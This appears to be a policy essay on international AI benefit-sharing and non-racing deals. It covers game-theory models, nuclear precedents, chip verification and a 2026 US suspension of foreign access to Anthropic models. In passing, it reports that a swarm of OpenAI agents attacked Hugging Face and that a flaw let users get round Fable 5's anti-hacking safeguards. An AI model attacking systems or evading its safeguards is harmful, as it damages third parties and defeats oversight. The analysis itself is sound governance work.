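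The leader loses 0.45 per period for every unit it shares. But a laggard that raced would make discoveries about as often as the leader shares a unit, and the leader would lose the same 0.45 for each one. The leader therefore loses almost nothing by sharing rather than racing. Sharing also guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first, and it prevents the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research.

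The danger to the deal is that the leader may want to withhold just one discovery and accept the race that follows. Stafford and Trager work through an example with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| ν (nu) | Chance that a state's research produces a discovery in a given period | 0.4 |
| θ (theta) | Chance that a discovery beyond the leader's knowledge is the breakthrough | 0.1 |
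| λφ (lambda times phi) | Damage from an accident times its chance, which gives the expected cost to each state of one state's research | 0.25 |
| α | Value of one unit of knowledge per period | 0.9 |
| τ | What the winner gains per period after the breakthrough | 1 |
| κ | What the loser loses per period after the breakthrough | 4 |

At a gap of one unit, the laggard refuses the deal. At two, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses.

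In the model with these values, withholding one discovery brings the leader 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.95) = 9 today. The race that follows lowers its payoff by about 6.7 at any gap, because the laggard causes accidents and learns slightly faster than it would under the deal. The leader also risks being overtaken, but this risk shrinks quickly as the gap grows.

| Gap | Leader's gain from withholding | Leader's loss from the race | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Who refuses the deal |
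|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 35% | Laggard |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 24% | Nobody |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 17% | Leader |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 12% | Leader |

A laggard that is one unit behind has about a one in three chance of winning, and losing is so bad that it prefers to race. At two units, its chance is too small to justify the research and the extra accidents, while the leader still finds the race a little too dangerous. At three units, the laggard would gladly accept a deal, but the leader no longer needs one and would rather keep its discovery.

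Stafford and Trager then lower κ from 4 to 1, so that losing the race is much less harmful, and find no deal at any gap. The laggard would accept even at a gap of one, but the leader would not. In this model the leader shares because being overtaken would be terrible for it, and with κ at 1 it would lose only about 7.8 from a race, less than the 9 it gains by withholding.

### When distance does and doesn't matter

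The leader also has a reason to share with a laggard that will never catch up, because that laggard can still cause accidents. The payoffs imply that the leader shares, however far behind the laggard is, if the expected accident cost is at least α/2. In the example this cost is 0.25 and α/2 is 0.45, so accidents alone are not enough to make the leader share.

With the example's other values unchanged, a laggard that is far behind faces roughly three possibilities. If α is below about 0.33, its own discoveries don't cover the cost of research, and it gives up without an offer. If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue its research, but the leader will share with it however far behind it is, to prevent accidents. If α is above 0.5, the leader shares only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. Stafford and Trager call this last pattern the Goldilocks effect and add that if α is high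 enough, no gap leads to sharing.

Sharing depends partly on denial, but export controls that push the laggard from two units behind to four also remove the leader's reason to share.

The deal also requires the breakthrough to be fairly far off. In the example, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. If θ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the average wait falls to about eight periods, and the model no longer produces a deal at any gap. The laggard refuses until it is five units behind, because it would have little time to enjoy the shared knowledge before it lost, but the leader stops sharing once the gap exceeds three.

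In the model, each discovery also has the same chance of being the breakthrough, so neither state can tell when the breakthrough is near. Real governments might be able to tell, for example if AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors. A laggard could then reasonably conclude that few deliveries were left. Such a trade is therefore easier to make early, when the breakthrough seems distant, though governments may not yet see a reason to make one.

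### Why payments can fail where knowledge works

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race has problems, though it looks simpler than sharing knowledge with it. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. The problem with regular payments is that the gap grows while the leader pays, because only the leader continues its research.

Suppose a laggard gives up on its own once it is six units behind. The leader can then stop paying, and the laggard still won't race. At five units, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery may end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at five. The same reasoning applies at four, at three, and so on back to the start, so the two never make the deal.

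Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard the same, so the laggard can threaten to resume racing as credibly in the fiftieth period as in the first. That threat keeps the leader sharing.

In Stafford and Trager's model, both kinds of deal work for some parameter values, and only payments work for others. Payments can last if discoveries are rare, because even a leader one discovery away from stopping them will probably keep paying for a long time. Only knowledge sharing works when basic discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still a long way off. Many people would have described AI in the early 2020s this way.

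API access is a payment in this sense. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote as a way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. A country with access to a better model each year becomes richer, and perhaps better at science, but if it has stopped building models, it falls further behind in its ability to build them. After ten years the leader could end access, and the laggard could do little about it. API access is not purely a payment, however, because customers can learn something through distillation. That is a security problem for the leader, but it would help the laggard preserve its threat.

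Most of the AI proposals offer access or money, so the model supports them less than it might seem to. It instead supports transferring knowledge about how to build AI. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. In Justen's terms, this is probably power sharing, because it leaves the recipient able to compete.

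The model supports Justen's point that revocable benefits are safe for the giver but hard for the recipient to rely on. In *Sharing the AI Windfall* he also doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced AI development, since China might fear that it would give up a lot and get little in return. He thinks the United States might also have to offer China some power.

### What if one side can cheat in secret?

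So far, each state has been able to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also test two variants in which one state can't.

In the hidden-research variant, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats has to hide its discoveries by not using them, so it earns nothing from them until it stops hiding them. Meanwhile it keeps receiving knowledge from the leader, so it never falls further behind than it was when the deal began. If it causes an accident, the leader realises it has cheated and ends the deal.

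Sometimes the laggard would gain from this kind of cheating, so the leader expects it and never agrees to share. But the laggard wouldn't gain if the breakthrough is likely to be many periods away, or if accidents are very common or damaging. For some parameter values, the laggard would not cheat even if nobody could catch it, because research costs money and it receives the leader's knowledge anyway. Stafford and Trager also think the ability to cheat a little could help, since it might persuade a hesitant laggard to join.

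In the hidden-discoveries variant, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it can't insist on one unit for every discovery. Instead, the leader promises one unit at fixed intervals, and the gap between them depends on how often the leader makes discoveries. Suppose the leader is two units ahead and owes one unit every two periods. If it has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, there is about a 5 percent chance that it finds nothing in six periods. In that case, it gives away its whole lead by the fourth period and has nothing to offer in the sixth. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends. Stafford and Trager still find values for which both states would accept such a deal.

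These results are encouraging, but each variant hides the actions of only one state. The United States and China would both have secrets, and the draft does not test that case.

The deal is easier to accept because it proceeds in small steps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging AI agreements by how much the first state to cheat improves its chance of winning. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader that withholds one discovery starts the race three units ahead instead of two, raising its chance of winning from 76 to 83 percent. If the agreement instead delivered ten units once a decade, skipping a single delivery would be much more tempting.

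### More than two states

The model has only two players, but Stafford and Trager think its main lessons carry over to larger groups, as in the NPT. They do if the laggards are all about equally far behind. If one is a single unit behind and another is two, the nearer one refuses the trade and races. The leader can then no longer guarantee that it will win, which was much of its reason for trading with the other. Each laggard also has to consider whether a third state will win while it holds back.

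A laggard can rely more on the offer when two leading states can share the technology, because if it loses one supplier it may turn to the other, as buyers of research reactors did. But the competition also weakens each leader's power to demand anything in return.

### Measuring the gap

Both states in the model know exactly how many units the other has. Stafford and Trager set aside the hard question of how anyone would count units of AI knowledge. Even "six months behind" can mean two different things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead. Suppose the follower is where the leader was six months ago but has more chips than the leader had then. It might cover the same ground in four months, so a leader that relied on the calendar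 lag would overestimate its safety.

Better measurement could also make things worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that can gain speed by giving up safety. When such states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, openness reduces the danger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Many people expect the race for advanced AI to be that decisive. Negotiators who measured the gap would be taking a risk, because they might find that it is very small.

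Stafford and Trager's own model leaves out this choice between speed and safety, since research always carries the same chance of an accident. A companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), lets each state either use a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it takes dangerous shortcuts because they are its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

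When a trade fails, a leader that refuses to share with a hostile rival three units behind may face one that is careless as well as determined. Sharing enough to let the rival catch up could be safer, though few governments would agree to that.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk, so sharing safety research is less simple than it looks. States may respond to the added safety by using a more powerful and dangerous version than they would have dared to before. This is more likely when the states are not very hostile to each other. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk.

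### Accidents that end the game

In Stafford and Trager's model, an accident causes some loss, and then the game continues. If an accident could permanently ruin both sides, each would have a reason to hold back even without a trade.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this case with two AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses its speed, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the most capable system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

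Suppose safety advances at half the speed of a racing company, and the leader starts level with safety. After six months, the leader is three months of racing ahead of safety. If the leader then pauses, safety needs six months to catch up. The disaster can still happen during the pause, because the risk comes from systems that already exist.

The companies race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they pace themselves. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes only so far ahead of safety and then waits. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both advanced at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Two companies that are level would then do better by pacing together once racing carried a disaster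 risk of about 5 percent a year. Each might still be tempted to get ahead, so a shared interest in pacing isn't always enough.

Under pacing, the leader offers no benefits and restrains itself because the disaster would hurt it too. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while, since a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. So when both sides believe the danger is grave, the leader may do more good by revealing what it has built than by offering benefits. When they disagree about the danger, as governments may, a trade is more useful, because the laggard may want the leader's knowledge even if it doesn't share the leader's fears.

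### What the winner may do with the breakthrough

In Stafford and Trager's model, the loser suffers a harm, κ, whatever the winner has promised. But a leader could try to make defeat less frightening, for example by promising not to use the breakthrough against the laggard.

Suppose the laggard believes the leader's promise to use a victory with restraint, so the laggard's κ, the harm from losing, falls to 1 per period while the leader's stays at 4. With the example's other values unchanged, the trade then works at gaps of one and two units, instead of only two. The leader fears losing as much as before, so it still shares, and the laggard has less reason to gamble. Lowering κ for both states, by contrast, destroyed the deal. A believable promise of restraint can thus help secure an agreement that sharing alone would not.

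Such a promise is hard to believe, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes two problems. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has shifted. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to break its promise. Second, governments and the people in them change, so a rival can learn little from even a sincere promise about who will hold power later.

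Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the worst case. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States is close to getting it, or that Washington would abuse it, in which case moderate reassurance might be enough. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games that simulate AI races, also describes getting the parties to honour the agreement as a central challenge for any deal to share AI's benefits and protect other countries' sovereignty.

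A frightened laggard could also attack, which Stafford and Trager's model doesn't allow. Patell and Guest worry mainly that an adversary might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI at all.

### Buying off a bomb

The political scientist William Spaniel includes the threat of war in his theory of how states bargain over nuclear weapons. In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019), he objects that existing theories cover whether a state can afford the bomb and get it without being attacked, but leave out what its opponents might offer in exchange for the state not acquiring it.

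In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) models a rising state, which could build the bomb, and a declining state, which would lose influence if that happened. He finds three reasons why the rising state may not build. It may fear a preventive war, or it may find the bomb too expensive. If neither stops it, the declining state may make concessions roughly equal to what the weapons programme is worth.

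An invented example shows how such concessions can satisfy both states. Two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, and the rising state gets 30. With the bomb it could insist on 50, but building and keeping the bomb would cost 8 a year, leaving it with 42. Any deal that gives it between 42 and 50 without the bomb is at least as good for both states as letting it build one, because they divide the 8 saved. If the bomb cost 25 a year, the rising state would end up with 25, less than the 30 it already gets, so its opponent could safely offer no concession. If the bomb would raise its share to 90, its opponent might prefer to attack.

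The cost of building therefore has to be "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive", according to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of the theory. Spaniel's condition resembles Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks effect, in which the gap, rather than the cost, has to be neither too large nor too small. The post lists Libya, South Korea and Australia as cases where such agreements succeeded.

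Spaniel's concessions can last where Stafford and Trager's payments often fail, even though they don't have to include any nuclear knowledge, because the threat behind them lasts. In Spaniel's basic model, a state that could build a bomb this year can still build one next year, and it starts building if its opponent stops making concessions. This fits nuclear weapons fairly well, since a simple fission bomb did not become useless when the superpowers built better ones.

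A state that stopped developing frontier AI in 2026 and resumed in 2030 would have to catch up with four years of progress, perhaps with old chips. Spaniel's theory allows for a similar problem. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk he gave, offers one explanation for why states build the bomb even when a deal is possible, which is that they expect to lose the ability to build it later. A laggard in AI has good reason to expect the same. Concessions alone are therefore likely to work less well for AI than they did for the bomb, unless the laggard can preserve enough talent and computing power to start again.

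### Racing for a better offer

Justen warns that rewarding states for slowing AI development could lead them to speed it up. If governments believe that the United States will reward them well for stopping an AI programme, they have a reason to build one that it would want stopped. A large offer could also make AI seem more important than they had thought, and so intensify the race it was meant to prevent.

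Both theories strengthen the worry that offering deals encourages states to become more threatening. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard three units behind gets no offer but a laggard two units behind gets one, so the prospect of a deal makes catching up more attractive. In Spaniel's theory, the concessions match the value of the weapons programme. Neither model includes what states might spend beforehand to make themselves more threatening. A state that caught up to get a better offer might also turn it down, because once it was one unit behind it might prefer to keep going.

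A leader could reduce the incentive to race by basing each country's terms on how advanced it was on a date before the offer was known. Countries would have to agree on how to measure AI capability, and those that had fallen behind for other reasons would resent the terms. Alternatively, the leader could give the same benefits to every country that keeps the rules, whether or not it could ever have competed, which is closer to O'Keefe's plan. Countries would then gain nothing by starting a programme just to trade it away. But a country without a programme has nothing to resume if the leader stops sharing, so it would have to rely on the leader's goodwill or on other members of the agreement.

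## Would sharing AI spread dangerous capabilities as reactors did?

In Stafford and Trager's model, a deal in which the laggard agrees not to race is most likely to last when the leader shares knowledge, because the laggard can then still threaten to start racing. The same knowledge would also help the laggard build what it promised not to build. Nuclear suppliers had this problem too. When Canada stopped helping India in 1974, India still had the reactor and the engineers who ran it.

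How much sharing AI would spread dangerous capabilities, as sharing reactors did, depends mostly on what the leader shares. Some things are of little use to the recipient once a deal ends, while others remain useful for years.

### What the recipient keeps when the deal ends

The table ranks the gifts roughly by how much they add to a recipient's lasting ability to build frontier systems, from least to most. Some rankings depend on the terms of the gift.

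| What the leader shares | What the recipient still holds afterwards | Help in building frontier systems | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | The products, and perhaps the recipe | Almost none | It can stop deliveries |
| Narrow models | A copy of the weights | Little | Not once the weights have left |
| API access | Saved answers and software | Some | Yes, at once |
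| Older general models | A copy of the weights | Little, if similar models are free to download | No |
| Money | Whatever it bought | Depends on whether it can buy chips | Only future payments |
| Cloud compute | Any models it trained | A lot while it lasts | Yes, at once |
| Chips | The chips | A lot for several years | No, but it can stop sending new ones |
| Frontier weights | A copy of the weights | A lot | No |
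| Training knowledge | Skilled people and methods | The most, if it has chips | No |

Finished products are the safest thing to share. A leader could use a powerful model at home to design a medicine, then export the medicine. Nuclear suppliers could have done much the same by shipping medical isotopes instead of the reactors that make them. But much of AI's value comes from people using it in their daily work, so a leader that exported only finished products would have much less to offer.

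API access spreads capabilities through distillation, and it may come to spread more by helping customers do AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect. A customer could then use the leader's model to help build a competitor to it. The provider could refuse such requests, but a lot of AI research looks like ordinary programming.

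The risk of sharing money is hard to judge, because money helps develop dangerous capabilities only if the recipient can buy advanced chips. Earmarking the money for hospitals does little to reduce this risk, since the country can then spend its own health budget on chips.

Older model weights will seldom be both safe to share and valuable to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. If the best open models are six months behind the best closed ones, a leader that shares the weights of a year-old model gives away almost nothing new. That makes the gift safe, but it also leaves the recipient with little reason to promise anything in return.

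Knowledge of how to train models stays useful longer than chips or frontier weights, which lose value as newer ones overtake them. Someone who knows how a developer trained this year's best model, including which experiments failed, has a good start on training next year's. Such knowledge is the closest counterpart to the skills people learned at research reactors. But it is of limited use without chips, so a leader that shares it while controlling the chip supply keeps some leverage over the recipient.

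The table doesn't rank every danger. For example, a narrow model for designing proteins might help someone design a toxin, even though they wouldn't learn from it how to build a general model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing defensive applications, such as cybersecurity and pandemic detection, carries fewer risks than most other forms of sharing.

### Passing safety methods to a rival

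A leader may want its rival to have one kind of training knowledge, namely how to keep AI systems under control. The United States faced a similar choice over whether to share permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) examines when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals. In the early 1960s, it told the Soviet Union about the basic idea of the locks on nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, it withheld more complex safety technology from China but worked with Russia on complex methods for securing nuclear material.

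Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. The idea of a coded lock can be explained in a conversation, and Soviet engineers could design their own lock without seeing an American warhead. An advanced lock is part of the weapon's design, so explaining it properly requires explaining some of the weapon. Specialists also have to work together for a long time to pass on what they know. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) writes that exchanging complex technology takes a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. American laboratory scientists had built up some of that trust with their Russian counterparts by working together, but they had much less of it with their Chinese counterparts.

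Some AI safety methods are simple in this sense. A developer can tell a rival which dangerous abilities to test for, report an accident, or recommend that no single employee be able to copy the weights, without revealing how its models work. Methods for training a model to behave well, or for working out what it is computing, are more like the advanced locks, because they depend on details of the model and can also make it more useful. For example, training chatbots to follow instructions improved their behavior and also made them better products.

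RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk management protocols and incident reporting. This is a sensible start, but if advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, the complex methods will probably matter most, and by Ding's account countries can't share those without technical cooperation. RAND also says that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, so even modest talks about incidents are useful if engineers take part as well as diplomats.

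### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a nuclear-style bargain is unworkable for AI because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no essential ingredient that a few countries can withhold, and gains strategic value gradually.

AI has so many uses that it is hard to find a harmless part to share. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The article overstates the case in saying that neither process has a peaceful purpose, since Japan separates plutonium for reactor fuel. Still, suppliers could identify those processes and forbid them. With AI, as the article says, no "mode" separates peaceful from harmful systems.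 A general model that can help a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also find those flaws for a thief. A developer can train the model to refuse the thief, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

The difference in strategic value is that even a crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas an old AI model is just worse than a newer one. This makes it harder to define what a country would agree not to build, because its models can improve without crossing an obvious line. According to the commentary, superintelligence might be an exception if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage. This exception matters because, under Aschenbrenner's plan and several others, countries would give up superintelligence in particular.

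AI can also spread more widely than reactors because model weights can be copied. France's help with the reactor at Dimona gave a reactor only to Israel, whereas every country can get a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network did sell centrifuge technology to several customers, but each still had to get a large number of machines running. A single leak of frontier weights could therefore undo an AI agreement everywhere, while one bad decision by a nuclear supplier could help one country get the bomb.

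AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies instead, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are good models for ordinary uses of AI. But civil aviation standards work because every country wants safe aircraft, and they don't require any country to do without aircraft. If some AI systems are too dangerous for anyone to build without strict controls, standards for other systems don't address that danger.

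### Can chips play the part of enriched uranium?

Advocates of controlling compute answer that AI does have an ingredient to withhold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, based partly on the nuclear regime, that would stop anyone from training models above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can supply the hardware. TSMC leads in making chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

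AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, that Chinese companies can learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It contrasts chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which it treats as scarce minerals. That contrast is too sharp, because natural uranium is fairly common and most countries lacked a plant to enrich it. Pakistan eventually built one from stolen designs. Like enriched uranium, chips are hard to make, but the ability to make them can spread.

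A better objection is that there is no safe grade of AI chip. Reactor fuel with 5 percent U-235 can't explode like a bomb, however much of it a country has, but an AI chip in a hospital can train part of a frontier model. Chips become dangerous when very many of them work together, so suppliers would have to control how many a country has and how it connects them. However, chip suppliers have leverage that the supplier of heavy water for India's reactor never had, because a country that stops receiving new chips soon falls behind, whereas enriched uranium keeps for millions of years.

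The most serious long-run problem is that AI needs less and less compute to reach the same performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods would soon make any fixed compute limit out of date. They suggest that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This can work for a while, but each reduction subjects more users to the controls and makes the system more expensive to run.

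### Triggers based on what a model can do

In a series of posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author argue for looking at AI's abilities instead of its hardware, because AI has no counterpart to weapons-grade material. They also worry that withholding chips could deepen divisions between countries and even provoke an arms race.

One proposal is to use "if-then commitments". A Carnegie Endowment primer (2024) defines these as promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model. For example, a country might promise that if one of its models can help an amateur make a biological weapon, nobody will publish its weights. Development can continue as long as tests find no such ability.

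A limit triggered by dangerous capabilities would require less of the laggard than giving up frontier AI, and it can apply to the leader on the same terms. It would also give the leader a rule for sharing, under which it could share any model that stays below the trigger. But the trigger depends on tests, which can miss dangers. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Testing also happens only after at least some training, by which time the developer may already have a dangerous model and a thief may already have a copy. A compute limit applies earlier but is cruder, because it restricts large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones.

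A compute limit could determine which models get tested, and the test results could determine what protections each model needs. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" combines limits and tests in roughly this way.

The triggers have also become less hypothetical. The Carnegie primer said in 2024 that even the most powerful models could not yet pose such risks from cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. That is out of date at least for cyberattacks, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

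### Promises from countries that are only months behind

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the models anyone can download are probably not much further behind.

A laggard's promise not to develop an ability is worth something only if the laggard doesn't already have the ability and nobody has published it. The promise is worth more from a laggard close behind the leader than from a distant one, because the close one would otherwise have the ability soon. If Portugal promised not to build superintelligence, for example, the leader would gain very little.

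But a laggard close behind the leader can also break its promise quickly. The 1946 consultants estimated that if a state diverted reactor fuel, others would have two or three years to respond. If a laggard needs six months to catch up and inspectors notice the breach after three months, other countries have only three months left. This danger is greatest early in a deal. A laggard that has honoured the deal for several years has more catching up to do, although it can make the same progress faster than the leader did if the leader's methods have become known.

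The number of laggards matters as well. Suppose three countries are within a year of the leader and two of them agree to hold back. If the third catches up and publishes its model's weights, the other two get the technology without breaking their word, and the leader has given them benefits in return for a delay of at most a year. A company in the leader's own country could have the same effect by publishing its weights. Agreements to hold back therefore achieve little unless they cover everyone who could soon publish a frontier model, and the leader would have to stop its own companies from publishing theirs.

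### Checking that a recipient is not training frontier models

In theory, a trade can work even if some research stays hidden, but the leader would want to know how a recipient uses its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this monitoring into tracking new chips, checking how known chips are used, and finding undeclared chips.

New chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because so few factories make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor.

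Checking how known chips are used is harder but still manageable. Inspectors could watch a data centre with tamper-proof cameras and measure its power use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of the declared work on other chips. If the results don't match, or the declared work accounts for only half of the computing time, the chips have been doing something else. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient, but they don't address whether governments would allow it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the proposed mechanisms aren't ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to the chips.

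Undeclared chips are the weak point because small data centres are hard to detect. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

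These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000. Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

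Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The table shows how long such a site would take to reach the training limits in four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, if each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

| Limit on training one model | Proposed by | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
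|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft treaty | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | Two other plans | 8 years | 9 or 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing the highest limit but would be of little use for the lowest. Hidden sites will become a bigger problem as training becomes more efficient and the limits come down.

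Undeclared chips are much easier to find in a country that has few chips when the agreement starts, because inspectors can track all those that arrive later. But such a country is usually too far behind in AI for its restraint to matter much. China, whose restraint would matter most, already has a large stock of chips and is learning to make its own.

Export controls give some idea of what works now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that governments or companies could start using within about a year. These are six of them.

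| What it checks | Method | In use for export controls? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits by inspectors | Yes | High |
| Where the chips are | Measuring how fast a chip replies | Not yet | High |
| Where the chips are | Asking for randomly chosen chips back | Not yet | High |
| Who has them | Background checks on buyers | Yes | Medium |
| What they are for | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | To some extent | Low |
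| What they are for | Auditing how much compute cloud providers supply | Not yet | Medium |

The reply-time method relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a trusted server within five thousandths of a second, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. The method can't locate a chip that is still in a crate, because the chip can't answer.

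Inspection visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run. They also describe the American agency that enforces the controls as short of money and modern technology, so they would give much of the work to exporters and private auditors.

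The ratings are highest for locating chips and lowest for determining what they are doing. Checking a promise not to train frontier models requires knowing what the chips are doing, so the best methods available in late 2026 provide only part of what is needed.

Research is even harder to check than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Large experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

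Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, and AI programs that read a company's code and report only violations. Some have precedents in other fields. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has ever done so. Other measures are not ready. An AI program that checks code, for instance, would have to be hard to trick, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that the company had shown it all the code.

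Scher guesses that making the research illegal might reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A recipient could still keep a small group working on new methods with a few chips, without training anything large, so that it would be better prepared to catch up if the deal ended. A leader would have great difficulty detecting such a group, so it might do better to allow small-scale research openly and reserve its inspectors for the large data centres.

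## Would the leader keep sharing once others had stopped competing?

A recipient would want to keep a small research group going, mainly as insurance against the leader. The leader can end access to its models in a day, and the recipient's own programme would be hard to restart if it had been stopped for several years.

The less the recipient trusts the leader to keep sharing, the more the leader has to offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recipient loses 100 by giving up its own programme and gains 15 a year from the benefits. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the leader stops sharing, the benefits last ten years on average and add up to 150, so the recipient should accept. If the chance is 20 percent, they last five years on average and add up to 75, so it should refuse unless the leader offers more than 20 a year. At 30 percent, the leader has to offer more than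 30 a year. In practice it would have to offer even more, because each year without a programme makes it harder for the recipient to restart one.

Some benefits need more trust than others. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that a state can easily tell whether it has received cash, but not whether it is really under another country's nuclear protection. API access is as easy to check as cash, because the state can see whether the model responds to its requests.

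### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

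Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. Whoever was right, the order applied to allies and rivals alike, and did not depend on foreign customers having broken any promise.

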